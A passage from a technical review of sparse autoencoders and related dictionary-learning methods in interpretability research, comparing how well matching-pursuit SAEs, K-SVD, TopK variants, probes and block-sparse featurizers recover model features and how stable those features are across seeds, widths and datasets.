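This result shows that MP-SAE can work well when features have the geometry it was designed for, but not that language models have this geometry. SynthSAEBench also arranges most of its features in trees but gives them nearly random directions, and MP-SAE recovers features poorly on it. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried deeper trees, the Matryoshka SAE still recovered features best. So a hierarchy of concepts is not enough on its own to make MP-SAE the better method.

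### Better reconstruction, worse features

For a 2025 post, *Training matching pursuit SAEs on LLMs*, Chanin trained MP-SAEs on the layer of Gemma-2-2B that Valentin and colleagues used. Each had about 32,000 latents and was trained on 300 million tokens. According to Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, these SAEs reconstructed embeddings unusually well but scored poorly on SAEBench, including on probing.

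DB-KSVD also finds its codes with matching pursuit, yet it was generally competitive on SAEBench. Matching pursuit alone evidently does not guarantee good scores. K-SVD may update atoms better than gradient descent does when both use matching pursuit, but the two experiments also differed in width, training data and the use of negative coefficients. Training both methods under the same conditions would be a valuable addition to the two-by-two test.

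Chanin and Garriga-Alonso studied the same problem on SynthSAEBench. They kept the number of features at 16,384 and varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1536. Features overlap more when there are fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, MP-SAE explained more of the variance, but its MCC and F1 fell. Every other SAE design explained less of the variance. The researchers conclude that MP-SAE improves its reconstruction by exploiting chance overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves.

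A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose the residual points in a random direction and the dictionary has 4096 randomly oriented atoms. In 1536 dimensions, the best atom removes about 1% of the residual's squared length. In 256 dimensions, it removes more than 5%, because the same number of atoms covers the smaller space more densely. Matching pursuit selects this best atom at every step. A one-pass encoder selects all its atoms at once, so it cannot choose any of them based on the residual left by the others.

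K-SVD's reconstruction advantage on DINOv2 was larger for the model with fewer dimensions. Valentin and colleagues suggest this may reflect a weakness of SAEs, but fitting overlap could also explain it. The two DINOv2 models differ in more than dimension, so these results don't show which explanation is right.

### Does a stronger encoder remove a limit?

The evidence for a real encoder limit is strongest when the dictionary is already correct. O'Neill and colleagues improved the codes without changing the atoms, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues' oracle produced nearly perfect codes when given the true dictionary. In both cases, a stronger coding method recovers something that a one-pass encoder misses.

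Problems seem to arise when the method also has to learn the atoms. A strong coding method can reach low error with many different dictionaries, so training may do less to make the atoms match real features. But O'Neill and colleagues' sparse coding learned better atoms than the SAE, the opposite of MP-SAE's result on SynthSAEBench.

Dictionary width is one likely reason for the disagreement. The dictionaries on SynthSAEBench were too narrow to hold every feature, and matching pursuit can use its spare picks to approximate the missing features with unrelated atoms. The dictionaries in O'Neill and colleagues' main experiments were wide enough to hold them all. The coding methods also differed, since O'Neill and colleagues' method adjusts all the coefficients together, whereas matching pursuit never removes an atom it has picked.

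One useful experiment on SynthSAEBench would be to run matching pursuit with all 16,384 true atoms. A high F1 would show that the coding method works and that the problem is in learning the dictionary. Another would be to include MP-SAEs in the full-width test proposed earlier, with 16,384 latents. If they recovered features well at that width, the narrow dictionary was the main problem. If they still reconstructed well but recovered features poorly, that would be much more convincing evidence that stronger encoders fit overlap.

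### Does the model use what the encoder finds?

Bricken and colleagues worried that a method could be "too strong" and find features that the model's later layers cannot read. O'Neill and colleagues reply that limiting the encoder to one pass is too restrictive, because embeddings are the product of many rounds of computation. This only partly answers the worry, since it concerns how the model produced the embedding and not how the model uses it next. Still, several later layers together can read more than a single linear map and threshold can, so the one-pass limit may be too strict.

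The language results for DB-KSVD are some evidence against the strongest version of the worry, that matching pursuit mostly finds features the model doesn't use. If that were true, it would be surprising for DB-KSVD to be competitive on both loss recovered and RAVEL, as it was, because both measure how the model behaves after its embeddings are changed. But these scores average over all the codes, including the many that a one-pass encoder would probably also find.

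A direct test would use embeddings on which the two coding methods disagree. For example, researchers could use one dictionary for both methods, choose an atom that seems to represent French, and find embeddings where matching pursuit activates the atom but the one-pass encoder does not. They could then subtract a fixed amount of the atom from each embedding, run the rest of the model, and measure how much the probability of French words falls.

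Subtracting the atom could affect French words even where the feature is absent, so the test needs two comparison groups. Embeddings where both methods activate the atom show the effect of removing a feature that is probably present. Embeddings where neither method activates it show the background effect. This background group should have inner products with the atom similar to those in the disputed cases, so that any difference in effect reflects what matching pursuit added.

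If the disputed cases resemble those where both methods agree that the atom is active, the model uses a feature that the one-pass encoder missed, so the encoder did limit feature extraction. If they resemble the background cases, matching pursuit found something the model does not use. The researcher would have to repeat the test for many atoms, because the result could differ between common and rare features.

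A test that takes less work compares whole reconstructions. The researcher uses the same dictionary for matching pursuit and the one-pass encoder, adjusts k until their squared errors match, and puts each reconstruction back into the model. If matching pursuit mainly fits overlap, its reconstructions should worsen next-word prediction more than the encoder's do.

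## Compare the features themselves across runs, methods and dictionary sizes

Two dictionaries can get the same score and still contain different atoms, or use the same atoms on different inputs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained four SAE designs on Pythia-160M, and all four scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on sparse probing. Between runs that differed only in random seed, the overlap in active latents was 0.38 for one design and 0.63 for another, where 1 would mean that both runs always used the same latents. K-SVD and SAEs could also get the same score with different features, so checking whether they learned the same ones requires comparing their atoms and codes directly.

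### How to match atoms and codes

The usual way to compare two dictionaries is to calculate the cosine similarity of every atom in one with every atom in the other, and count the pairs above a threshold. The result depends on the counting rule. Suppose run A has the atoms (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), run B has (0.96, 0.28) and (0, 1), and the threshold is 0.7. Both atoms in run A have similarities above the threshold with the first atom in run B (0.96 and 0.94), but not with the second.

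- If each atom may take its best partner, 100% of run A's atoms have a match.
- If each atom can belong to only one pair, 50% do.
- If a pair counts only when neither atom has another partner above the threshold, none do.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is a common threshold for matching atoms, and random directions in a space the size of Gemma's fall far below it. But it allows angles of up to 46°, which is too loose to show that two atoms are the same. If the comparison ignores signs, any two perpendicular pairs of atoms in the same plane will match, because even in the worst case, when one pair is rotated 45° from the other, the similarities are 0.71. A second count at 0.9 would show how many of the matches are close.

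A single K-SVD atom can represent what an SAE represents with two opposite atoms. A one-to-one matching that ignores signs could pair only one of those SAE atoms with the K-SVD atom, so the other would wrongly count as unmatched. It is fairer to list each K-SVD atom and its opposite separately, drop any direction that the codes never use, and match the rest to the SAE's atoms with signs included.

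Two runs can learn the same atoms and still return different codes, so the codes need a separate comparison. After matching the atoms, Nelson and colleagues take the latents that are active in either run and calculate the share that is active in both. In the earlier example, the embedding (2.2, 1.6) had one code that used d₁ and d₃ and another that used d₁ and d₂. If one run returned the first code and another run with the same three atoms returned the second, the overlap between the codes would be 1/3.

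Another approach is to correlate the activity of two latents over the same texts instead of comparing their atoms. This also works for dictionaries from different models, even when their atoms have different numbers of dimensions.

### What a match between K-SVD and SAEs would mean

The match rate between K-SVD and an SAE means little on its own, because two runs of the same method also differ. A useful experiment would train at least two dictionaries with each method, using the same embeddings, width and k, and compare agreement between methods with agreement within each method. If two SAEs shared 85% of their atoms and two K-SVD dictionaries shared 80%, a 78% match between the methods would mean that they find nearly the same atoms, while a 30% match would mean that they find different solutions.

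| Atoms | Codes | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Match about as well between methods as within them | Match | Both methods reach nearly the same solution |
| Match | Differ | The coding methods differ, or the dictionary allows several codes for one embedding |
| Differ, but groups of atoms span the same subspaces | Differ | Both capture the same information but divide it up differently |
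| Differ, and so do the subspaces | Differ | Several different solutions score alike |

The result in the top row would make a common optimum plausible and strengthen the case for a limit. It would not prove one, because both methods minimise nearly the same error, and the dictionary with the lowest error may mix features. The result in the bottom row would undermine the idea that the scores agree because there is a single best dictionary. The score could still have a limit, but the tie would not be evidence of which features a model has.

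Valentin and colleagues' scores and coherence measurements do not show which row applies. The studies below match SAEs with other SAEs, so they indicate how much agreement to expect but not whether K-SVD finds the same atoms as an SAE. Matching K-SVD atoms with SAE features would take little work on Gemma, where the SAEs are public.

### How much changes with the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. When they trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. They saw the same problem in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. They conclude that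 an SAE breaks down embeddings in a useful way but doesn't give a complete list of the features a model uses.

Other results suggest much greater consistency. Song and colleagues (2025) argued that researchers should prioritize consistent features, and Nelson and colleagues report that Song's team found TopK dictionaries to be stable by cosine similarity. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which 94% of the atoms in one dictionary had a similarity of at least 0.7 with an atom from another run. Those dictionaries had only 3072 atoms, and several atoms could apparently be matched to the same atom in the other run.

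Width explains at least part of the disagreement. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) retrained TopK SAEs of three widths with new seeds and matched their atoms one to one at a threshold of 0.7. The SAEs used embeddings from Google's gemini-embedding-2, which turns a whole text into a single vector of 3072 numbers.

| Width | k | Atoms matched in a run with another seed | Atoms matched at every larger width |
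|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) |

As the dictionary widens, the share of reproducible atoms falls, but their number keeps rising. Going from 4,096 to 32,768 atoms multiplied the number of reproducible ones by five. If the embeddings contained only 3,500 features that any sparse dictionary could recover, for example, a wider dictionary should still find about 3,500 reproducible atoms and fill the remaining places with arbitrary ones. On these embeddings, then, the narrower dictionary's width limited how many reproducible atoms it found.

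Returns diminish as the dictionary grows. Between 512 and 4,096 atoms, the count of reproducible atoms grew by 86 for every 100 atoms added, and between 4,096 and 32,768 it grew by 50. The slowdown could be the start of a real limit, or it could come from too little training. All of these SAEs trained for the same number of steps, and an average latent in the widest SAE was active on only a quarter as many training examples as one in the mid-sized SAE. Training the widest SAE for four times as long would help separate the two explanations.

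The atoms that change between runs may have little effect on the usual scores. Shi and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had weak individual effects and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. They also lay in subspaces that reappeared across runs, which suggests that different runs represented the same information along different axes. So K-SVD and SAEs could get equal scores because they share their most frequently used atoms, even if most of their rarer atoms differ. Reporting both an unweighted match rate and one weighted by how often the codes use each atom would show whether this is the case.

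Dictionaries can also agree because they were initialised the same way. The archetypal SAE has a reputation for stability, but Shi and colleagues note that Brzozowski and Chung traced this to an initialisation that is the same in every run. The design had no advantage in that study when runs were initialised independently. A comparison of K-SVD with an SAE should therefore not start both from the same set of embeddings.

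### A stable dictionary can still give unstable codes

Nelson and colleagues prove that some dictionaries allow two equally accurate encoders that activate different atoms. Their construction, which resembles the example with d₁, d₂ and d₃, includes two perpendicular atoms and two more in the same plane. Either pair can exactly encode any vector in that plane, so an SAE could learn these atoms perfectly in every run and still produce different codes.

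The theorem shows only that highly unstable dictionaries exist, although the paper's abstract describes the theory as showing that SAEs are highly unstable. The dictionary in the proof is very unusual because all its atoms lie in a k-dimensional subspace. With k = 40, a dictionary of 4096 atoms would cover only 40 of Pythia's 768 dimensions. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained dictionaries are also unstable.

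To study it, they relax the restricted isometry property so that it applies only to combinations of atoms that occur in practice. For a pair of embeddings, let S be the set of atoms active for at least one of them. The dictionary meets the approximate condition at level δ if, for almost every pair, it preserves the squared length of every code that uses only atoms in S to within a fraction δ.

They then prove that if two SAEs both meet this condition and reconstruct almost every embedding accurately, they must have nearly the same atoms and codes, apart from order and sign. The remaining difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The proof also assumes that the active sets are varied, so that no two atoms always appear together, and that the coefficients vary freely within each set. After the paper was accepted, they checked the proof by computer, found that their original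 version of this last assumption was too weak, and replaced it with a stronger one.

The theorem allows any kind of encoder, so it seems to apply to a K-SVD dictionary with matching pursuit as well. If both methods met its conditions, their agreement would follow from it. DB-KSVD's near-duplicate atoms are a problem, because a pair of them in S pushes δ close to 1. Accuracy is also a problem, because the SAEs in this study left 15–18% of each embedding's squared length unexplained on Pythia, which is far from zero.

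In practice, Nelson and colleagues measure something weaker than δ. For a set of atoms S, they calculate the average squared distance of the eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products from 1. For unit-length atoms, this equals

(1/|S|) × (the sum of squared inner products over all ordered pairs of different atoms in S).

For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the expected value is 79/768, or about 0.10. An ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia had a value of 0.183, and penalizing this quantity during training lowered it to 0.114, close to the random level. Because the value is an average, a low one does not establish that the theorem's condition holds with a useful δ. A single pair of atoms with an inner product of 0.99 would break the guarantee but raise the average by only about 0.025.

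### How far the changes improved stability

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK SAE in three steps. AbsTopK keeps the k values that are largest in absolute value, so coefficients can be negative, as in K-SVD. The identifiable SAE (iSAE) adds the penalty just described. iSAE-ME also replaces the one-pass encoder with one that refines its code five times.

On artificial data with 4096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, the overlap between two runs' active latents rose from 0.11 for TopK to 0.49 for AbsTopK and 0.997 for iSAE-ME. The penalty made no difference here. The TopK score is also an unfairly low baseline, because the generator made about half of the true coefficients negative. To represent both signs, a TopK SAE would need two atoms for each true one, or 8192 in total, but it had 4096.

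Results on embeddings from real models were mixed. The table covers SAEs with 4096 atoms and k = 40. Atom similarity is the average absolute cosine after one-to-one matching. In the last column, orthogonal matching pursuit replaced the SAE's encoder.

| Model | Design | Reconstruction error | Atom similarity | Overlap of active latents | Overlap with matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
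| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
| Pythia-160M | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |
| DINOv2-B | TopK | 0.217 | 0.836 | 0.519 | 0.320 |
| DINOv2-B | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.862 | 0.524 | 0.374 |
| DINOv2-B | iSAE | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 | 0.386 |
| DINOv2-B | iSAE-ME | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 | 0.305 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that two runs share about 23 of their 40 active latents on a typical embedding, and 0.631 means about 31. No version beat TopK on both reconstruction and overlap. AbsTopK and iSAE were more consistent but reconstructed slightly worse, while iSAE-ME cut the error by 11–12% and agreed less with itself from run to run. On Pythia, the most consistent design was AbsTopK, which other researchers had proposed earlier. (By another measure, the size of the difference between two runs' coefficients,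 iSAE-ME did improve on TopK for Pythia, from 0.49 to 0.30.)

The last column is the most informative for matching K-SVD with SAEs. For every design, matching pursuit gave less consistent codes across runs than the SAE's own encoder, even though it searches more carefully. It is probably more sensitive to small differences between two runs' atoms, since choosing a different atom early on changes the residual for every later choice. DB-KSVD uses a similar procedure, so its codes might differ from an SAE's even if the atoms match well. Coding both dictionaries with the same method, as in the two-by-two test, would avoid this.

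These results also weaken the case for a reconstruction limit. At the same width and k, iSAE-ME had a clearly lower error than TopK on both models, so TopK had not reached the lowest possible error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training difficulties cause most of the remaining inconsistency, though they say 4096 atoms may be too few.

### A theory of atomic features

Changing the dictionary size is a stricter test than changing the random seed, because a mixture of features that suits a small dictionary may not suit a large one. Peng and colleagues assume that every embedding is an exact sum of at most K atoms from a fixed list of M, each with a positive coefficient. They also assume that the list satisfies one half of the restricted isometry property, which prevents different sparse codes from producing nearly the same embedding.

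A uniqueness theorem limits when another dictionary could describe the same embeddings exactly. If every set of K atoms occurs together with sufficiently varied strengths, no other dictionary can describe them exactly using fewer than K atoms for every embedding. A dictionary with fewer atoms in total must use at least 2K of them for some embeddings.

They illustrate the idea with an example about vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might invent a single word for the pair, making each day's description one word shorter. But describing a tree without a pavement would then take the invented word plus another that cancels the pavement. If trees and pavements also appear separately, the ordinary words give shorter descriptions.

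This result applies to dictionaries that fit perfectly, and no trained dictionary does. The assumption about combinations is also far too strong for real text. For instance, it would require texts about John Coltrane that have nothing to do with music. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and say that one could take the strength of the conclusion as evidence against the assumption that atoms exist.

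Their second theorem, the recovery principle, is more practical, because it covers dictionaries that are too narrow and fit only approximately. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms except the m most common. A dictionary with m atoms recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m),

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. The atom has to be common compared with everything that does not fit in the dictionary. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the dictionary recovers more and more of the list, starting with the most common atoms.

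The theorem assumes that k equals the true K and that the dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The K-SVD comparison is meant partly to test the second assumption, by checking whether training gets close to the minimum.

It also guarantees very little. If the i-th most common atom has a probability proportional to 1/i², the guarantee covers roughly the c√m most common atoms, where m is the dictionary size and c is an unknown constant. Widening the dictionary from 4,096 to 131,072 atoms would raise √m only from 64 to 362.

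This explains why the theorem does not contradict the evidence that narrow SAEs mix features. On SynthSAEBench, an average embedding has at least six active features outside the 4,096 most common, so T(m) is at least 6. No probability can exceed 1, so the guarantee covers no atoms there unless C is below 1/6.

### Which atoms survive a change of width or data

To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of nine widths, from 512 to 131,072. They used two models to embed about 90 million texts, gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, whose embeddings have 4,096 dimensions. They raised k with the width, from 32 to 64 and then 128.

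In the dictionaries with 4,096 atoms, 72.6% of the atoms on the Gemini embeddings and 69.4% on the Nemotron embeddings had a match at all five larger widths. Matching by activity instead of direction gave 59.7% and 66.4%. These rates are surprisingly high, because earlier work had suggested that features keep changing as SAEs grow.

At 32,768 atoms, changing the width lost only slightly more features than changing the seed did, so much of the apparent instability with size may just be the instability between any two runs.

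"Persistent" slightly overstates the result, because Peng and colleagues matched each small dictionary separately with every larger one. Two atoms that each have a similarity of 0.7 with a third can be perpendicular to each other, so an atom's matches at different widths may not be similar to one another. The result also depends on k. Persistence fell to 58.7% and 63.6% when the SAEs with 4,096 atoms used the largest value, k = 128.

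They also trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms matched from one collection to another. For principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions with the most variance, the match rate was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because components with similar variance can rotate freely among themselves when the data change slightly. Eight of the ten pairs of collections also had at least one dataset in common, and one of those pairs shared about 31 million texts. This overlap may partly explain the higher match rates. Still, even the lowest rate, 26%, represents about 4,300 matched atoms, far more than chance could produce.

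More common features were more likely to match, both across widths and across collections. When the collections shared no dataset, a randomly chosen matched feature was more common than a randomly chosen unmatched one 84–93% of the time. The theory predicts this, but so would the much simpler explanation that any method has more data about common features and therefore estimates them more consistently.

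### Features that split, disappear and return

Studies of feature splitting seem to show that features don't persist as dictionaries widen. One latent often gives way to several narrower ones, such as separate latents for different uses of an apostrophe. The wider dictionary may have found finer features, but splitting can also lower the training loss when there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues with data from just two round clusters in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalties, a dictionary of 1000 randomly constructed latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary with two latents.

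Absorption has a similar cause. Suppose "dog" and "poodle" are perpendicular features, each with strength 1. "Dog" occurs alone in 30% of embeddings and together with "poodle" in 20%. With the correct atoms, the average sum of coefficients is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7. If the second atom becomes "dog plus poodle" and the "dog" latent stays silent whenever a poodle is present, the reconstruction is still exact, but the average sum falls to 0.5, or to 0.58 if the penalty accounts for the new atom's greater length. A TopK SAE has no penalty on this sum, but absorption lets it activate another latent in place of "dog".

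In this example, the atom for "dog" does not change. Two runs, one with absorption and one without, would match perfectly on that atom, and only comparing their codes would show that the latent misses 40% of the dogs in the run with absorption.

Chanin and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, found a case like this in Gemma-2-2B. A latent for words that start with S did not activate on the word "short", where a latent for that word activated instead. Removing the "short" latent made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter, while removing any other latent had little effect. Across their SAEs, absorption affected up to about 35% of cases and became more common as width increased.

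Peng and colleagues predict that such lost features should return once the dictionary is wide enough. Take the feature "pet" and its subtypes "cat" and "dog". A dictionary with one latent for these three features will learn a blend that fires for all pets. With two latents, it will learn "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent will fire for pets in general. With three, it can learn each feature separately.

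They found this pattern in the Gemini embeddings for four groups of words, those starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At width 512, the best latent for "a" fired on 88–100% of the words in each group. At width 2,048, it fired on every "ah" word but on only 24–39% of the words in each of the other groups. At width 131,072, it again fired on most words in every group (93–100%).

But k had quadrupled between the last two of those widths. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same k = 128 as the largest ones, the dip disappeared. In the "pet" example, the two blended atoms need one active latent per animal, while the three separate atoms need two, so blending is advantageous at any width if active latents are scarce. The lost features therefore came back at least partly because the SAEs could use more atoms at once, and greater width alone might not have been enough.

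This may also explain the conflict with the results on absorption, which came from comparing SAEs of different widths without raising k to match. If so, absorption in those SAEs results from how few atoms each code may use, not from a limit on sparse dictionaries in general. DB-KSVD's scores could shift for the same reason, and raising k together with m in both methods would test this.

Some evidence counts against stable atoms. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues trained a small second SAE on the 49,152 atoms of an SAE for GPT-2. The second SAE explained 55% of the atoms' variance using about four latents per atom, which suggests that many atoms in a wide dictionary are themselves combinations. Peng and colleagues would attribute this to a k that is too small. In their own SAEs, the median similarity between atoms for different "a" words fell from 0.144 at width 32,768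 to 0.008 at width 131,072, although k also doubled. Nobody seems to have repeated the GPT-2 test with a larger k.

### Does persistence show that features are real?

A method that finds the model's own features must give reproducible results, because if two runs give incompatible lists of features, at most one can be right. But reproducible results can still be wrong. PCA gives the same components every time it runs on the same data, and few researchers would call them the model's features.

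When an atom blends several features, the blend depends on how often those features occur together and on how many atoms the dictionary has. Changing either should change the blend, so an atom that persists across collections and dictionary widths is less likely to be an accident of one dictionary. The 26–59% shared across collections is therefore better evidence than agreement between seeds.

The latents may still reflect the texts more than the model. Peng and colleagues matched latents between the largest Gemini and Nemotron dictionaries by their activity on the same texts, and found about 11,000 matches out of 131,072, or 27,000 at a looser threshold of 0.5. They suggest that different models may share a set of concepts. However, Heap and colleagues' results on models with random weights suggest that some of this structure comes from the text itself. Latents for topics such as mechanical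 bearings or trade tariffs might match between two models simply because some texts discuss those topics and others don't.

Training the same SAEs on embeddings from a randomly initialised model would show how much of the persistence comes from the text. Training them on artificial vectors with the same covariance as the real embeddings, but no sparse structure, would show how much comes from the method. The simulations in Peng and colleagues' paper show that true atoms produce persistence, but they all contain true atoms, so they don't test whether persistence can occur without them.

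Their embeddings also differ from those in the K-SVD comparison. A text embedding model is trained to summarise a whole passage in one vector, which might make its features tidier than those in the middle of a language model. The K-SVD comparison on Gemma already covers two dictionary widths. Matching the narrow dictionaries with the wide ones, within each method and between methods, would show whether any K-SVD atoms persist and whether the same ones persist in SAEs.

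## Compare with methods outside sparse linear dictionaries

If another kind of method extracts more from the same embeddings than K-SVD and SAEs do, any limit they share comes from sparse linear dictionaries or their training, not from the embeddings. How much such a result proves depends on what the other method is given and what it must produce.

### Supervised probes

Supervised probes, which learn from labelled examples, detected common features almost perfectly in artificial data. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested such probes on real models. They collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. For each text, they took the last token's embedding at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, a larger relative of the model in the K-SVD comparison.

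Each SAE probe was a logistic regression fitted to 16 or 128 latents, which were chosen as in sparse probing. The ordinary probes used the whole embedding and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks. The score was the AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding SAE probes to a practitioner's options would raise the test score. Their imagined practitioner chose a probe for each dataset using separate validation data, because choosing by test score would favour whichever method had the most attempts. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly.

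They had expected SAEs to help more under difficult conditions, but found no overall advantage there either:

| Condition | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Little data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain from adding them |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No meaningful gain from adding them |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of the training labels flipped | Worse than logistic regression on average |
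| Changed test texts | Eight datasets, some with translated texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

One latent shows how the last failure can happen. It detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences but only 0.64 in French ones, because it had learned the English phrase rather than the concept.

Earlier work at Anthropic used latents from every token of a text and found a slight advantage for SAE probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues also used every token, the share of datasets on which SAE probes did better than ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the ordinary probes a good way to combine tokens too, so much of the apparent advantage had come from a weak baseline.

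These results show that the concepts are present in the embeddings and that a linear classifier can usually detect them, but not that the SAE lost the information. An SAE probe may do worse because the reconstruction omits part of the embedding, the concept is spread over more than 128 latents, or the encoder makes mistakes. Training ordinary probes on the SAE's reconstruction and on its error could separate these explanations. If a probe on the reconstruction did as well as one on the embedding, the dictionary would have kept the concept but split it across latents.

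Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs from SAEBench. The newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not significant. If ordinary probes also outperform SAE probes on this smaller model, then all eight designs score about the same and still fall short of what the embeddings allow. That would be a direct counterexample to the inference that dictionaries with similar scores have reached the limit of the embeddings, at least for classifiers that use few latents.

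A probe's success is weak evidence about the model's own features. For instance, a probe for "pet" could combine separate directions for "dog" and "cat" in a model that has no feature for pets. Shi and colleagues therefore place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale of claims about features. Stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

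Even a dictionary of true features might not outperform logistic regression, which can learn any direction that fits the labels. For this reason, Kantamneni and colleagues accept that the true features might offer only a mild advantage. The SAEs' weaker results are therefore a poor measure of how far they are from the right dictionary.

### The case for discovery

Unlike a probe, an SAE can be trained without anyone naming a concept or labeling examples of it, and it can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. On this view, comparing SAEs with probes tests them on a task they were not meant for.

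In Kantamneni and colleagues' work, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent for ungrammatical text kept firing on sentences that a dataset labelled grammatical. Many of them were in fact ungrammatical. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with the original label on 25% of a sample of 1,000 sentences. Where the two disagreed, the latent matched the vote more often than a logistic regression trained on the faulty labels did. However, when the researchers inspected sentences where the regression's prediction differed from the label, most of those labels were also wrong, so finding the labelling errors did not strictly require an SAE.

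In a more recent example, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*) looked for groups of latents that tend to fire together or exclude one another. One group, which they had not been looking for, represented the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. They also cite other researchers who have used SAEs to debug deployed models and to find candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

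These are real uses, but they do not measure how many concepts the SAEs missed. Peng and colleagues come closer by checking whether their dictionaries, trained without labels, had learned known concepts from three hierarchies: word prefixes, places and species. At every level, from broad to narrow, dictionaries with about 65,000 or 131,000 atoms recovered the concepts best. The smaller dictionaries had therefore not reached a limit on these concepts, although the number of active atoms also rose with dictionary size.

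If SAEs are defended as tools for discovery, a better method must find more concepts without labels than SAEs do. Using a probe to show that an embedding contains a concept is not enough. One could compare methods on this standard by hiding a list of concepts from them and counting how many each finds in the first thousand features that a person inspects. Neither the probing study nor the K-SVD comparison measures this.

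### Features that fill a curve or a surface

A closer rival to sparse dictionaries is an unsupervised method that defines features differently. A continuous concept, like the time of day in the earlier circle example, may lie on a manifold (a smooth curve or surface). *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates the difference with a helix, which spans three dimensions even though one number specifies a position along it. An SAE covers the helix with many latents, one for each short stretch, while a single group of three coordinates can represent the whole helix.

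Bhalla and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, found such shapes in Llama-3.1-8B for days of the week, colours, temperatures and years. The model also seems to use them. When the researchers gradually moved an embedding from the average for one day to the average for the next, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

A sparse linear dictionary can represent a manifold with a few atoms if they span the subspace that contains it. A circle needs two atoms if coefficients can be negative, as in K-SVD, and at least three if they cannot. Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal coding method will use such a group of atoms when reconstruction is accurate, s atoms span the manifold's s dimensions, and the coherence is below 1/(2s − 1), which is the earlier coherence condition with k = s. For a single circle, s = 2, so the coherence must be below 1/3. This is easy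 to meet in a high-dimensional space if no atoms are near-duplicates.

In practice, SAEs did not find the compact solution. Bhalla and colleagues trained five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama, with 64 to 256 active latents, and kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time and measured how much of its shape the group could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents matched the manifold's number of dimensions. Individual latents covered overlapping regions, such as particular days. On the manifold of years, many latents each fired on years ending in one particular digit.

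In artificial data with 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, a TopK SAE found compact groups most often with about four active latents. With fewer, it broke manifolds into unrelated pieces, and with many more, it used redundant latents for each point.

Bhalla and colleagues point out that an SAE code that reconstructs embeddings well must preserve their geometry, including these shapes. But a person who inspects one latent at a time sees "Wednesday" and "Thursday" without seeing the weekly cycle that connects them.

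### Block-sparse dictionaries

A block-sparse featurizer divides its atoms into blocks of b and keeps the k blocks whose coefficient vectors are longest. Every atom in an active block can contribute, with a positive or negative coefficient, so one block can represent an entire circle or helix.

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested three block methods on artificial data made by summing lines, circles, spheres and other shapes. It matched each true feature to one block and measured the share of the feature's variance that the block reconstructed. The score was 0.93–0.97 for the block methods, about 0.53 for a TopK SAE and 0.99 for an oracle. This comparison favours blocks, because a single SAE atom can capture at most half the variance of an evenly filled circle, even if the whole SAE reconstructs the circle perfectly.

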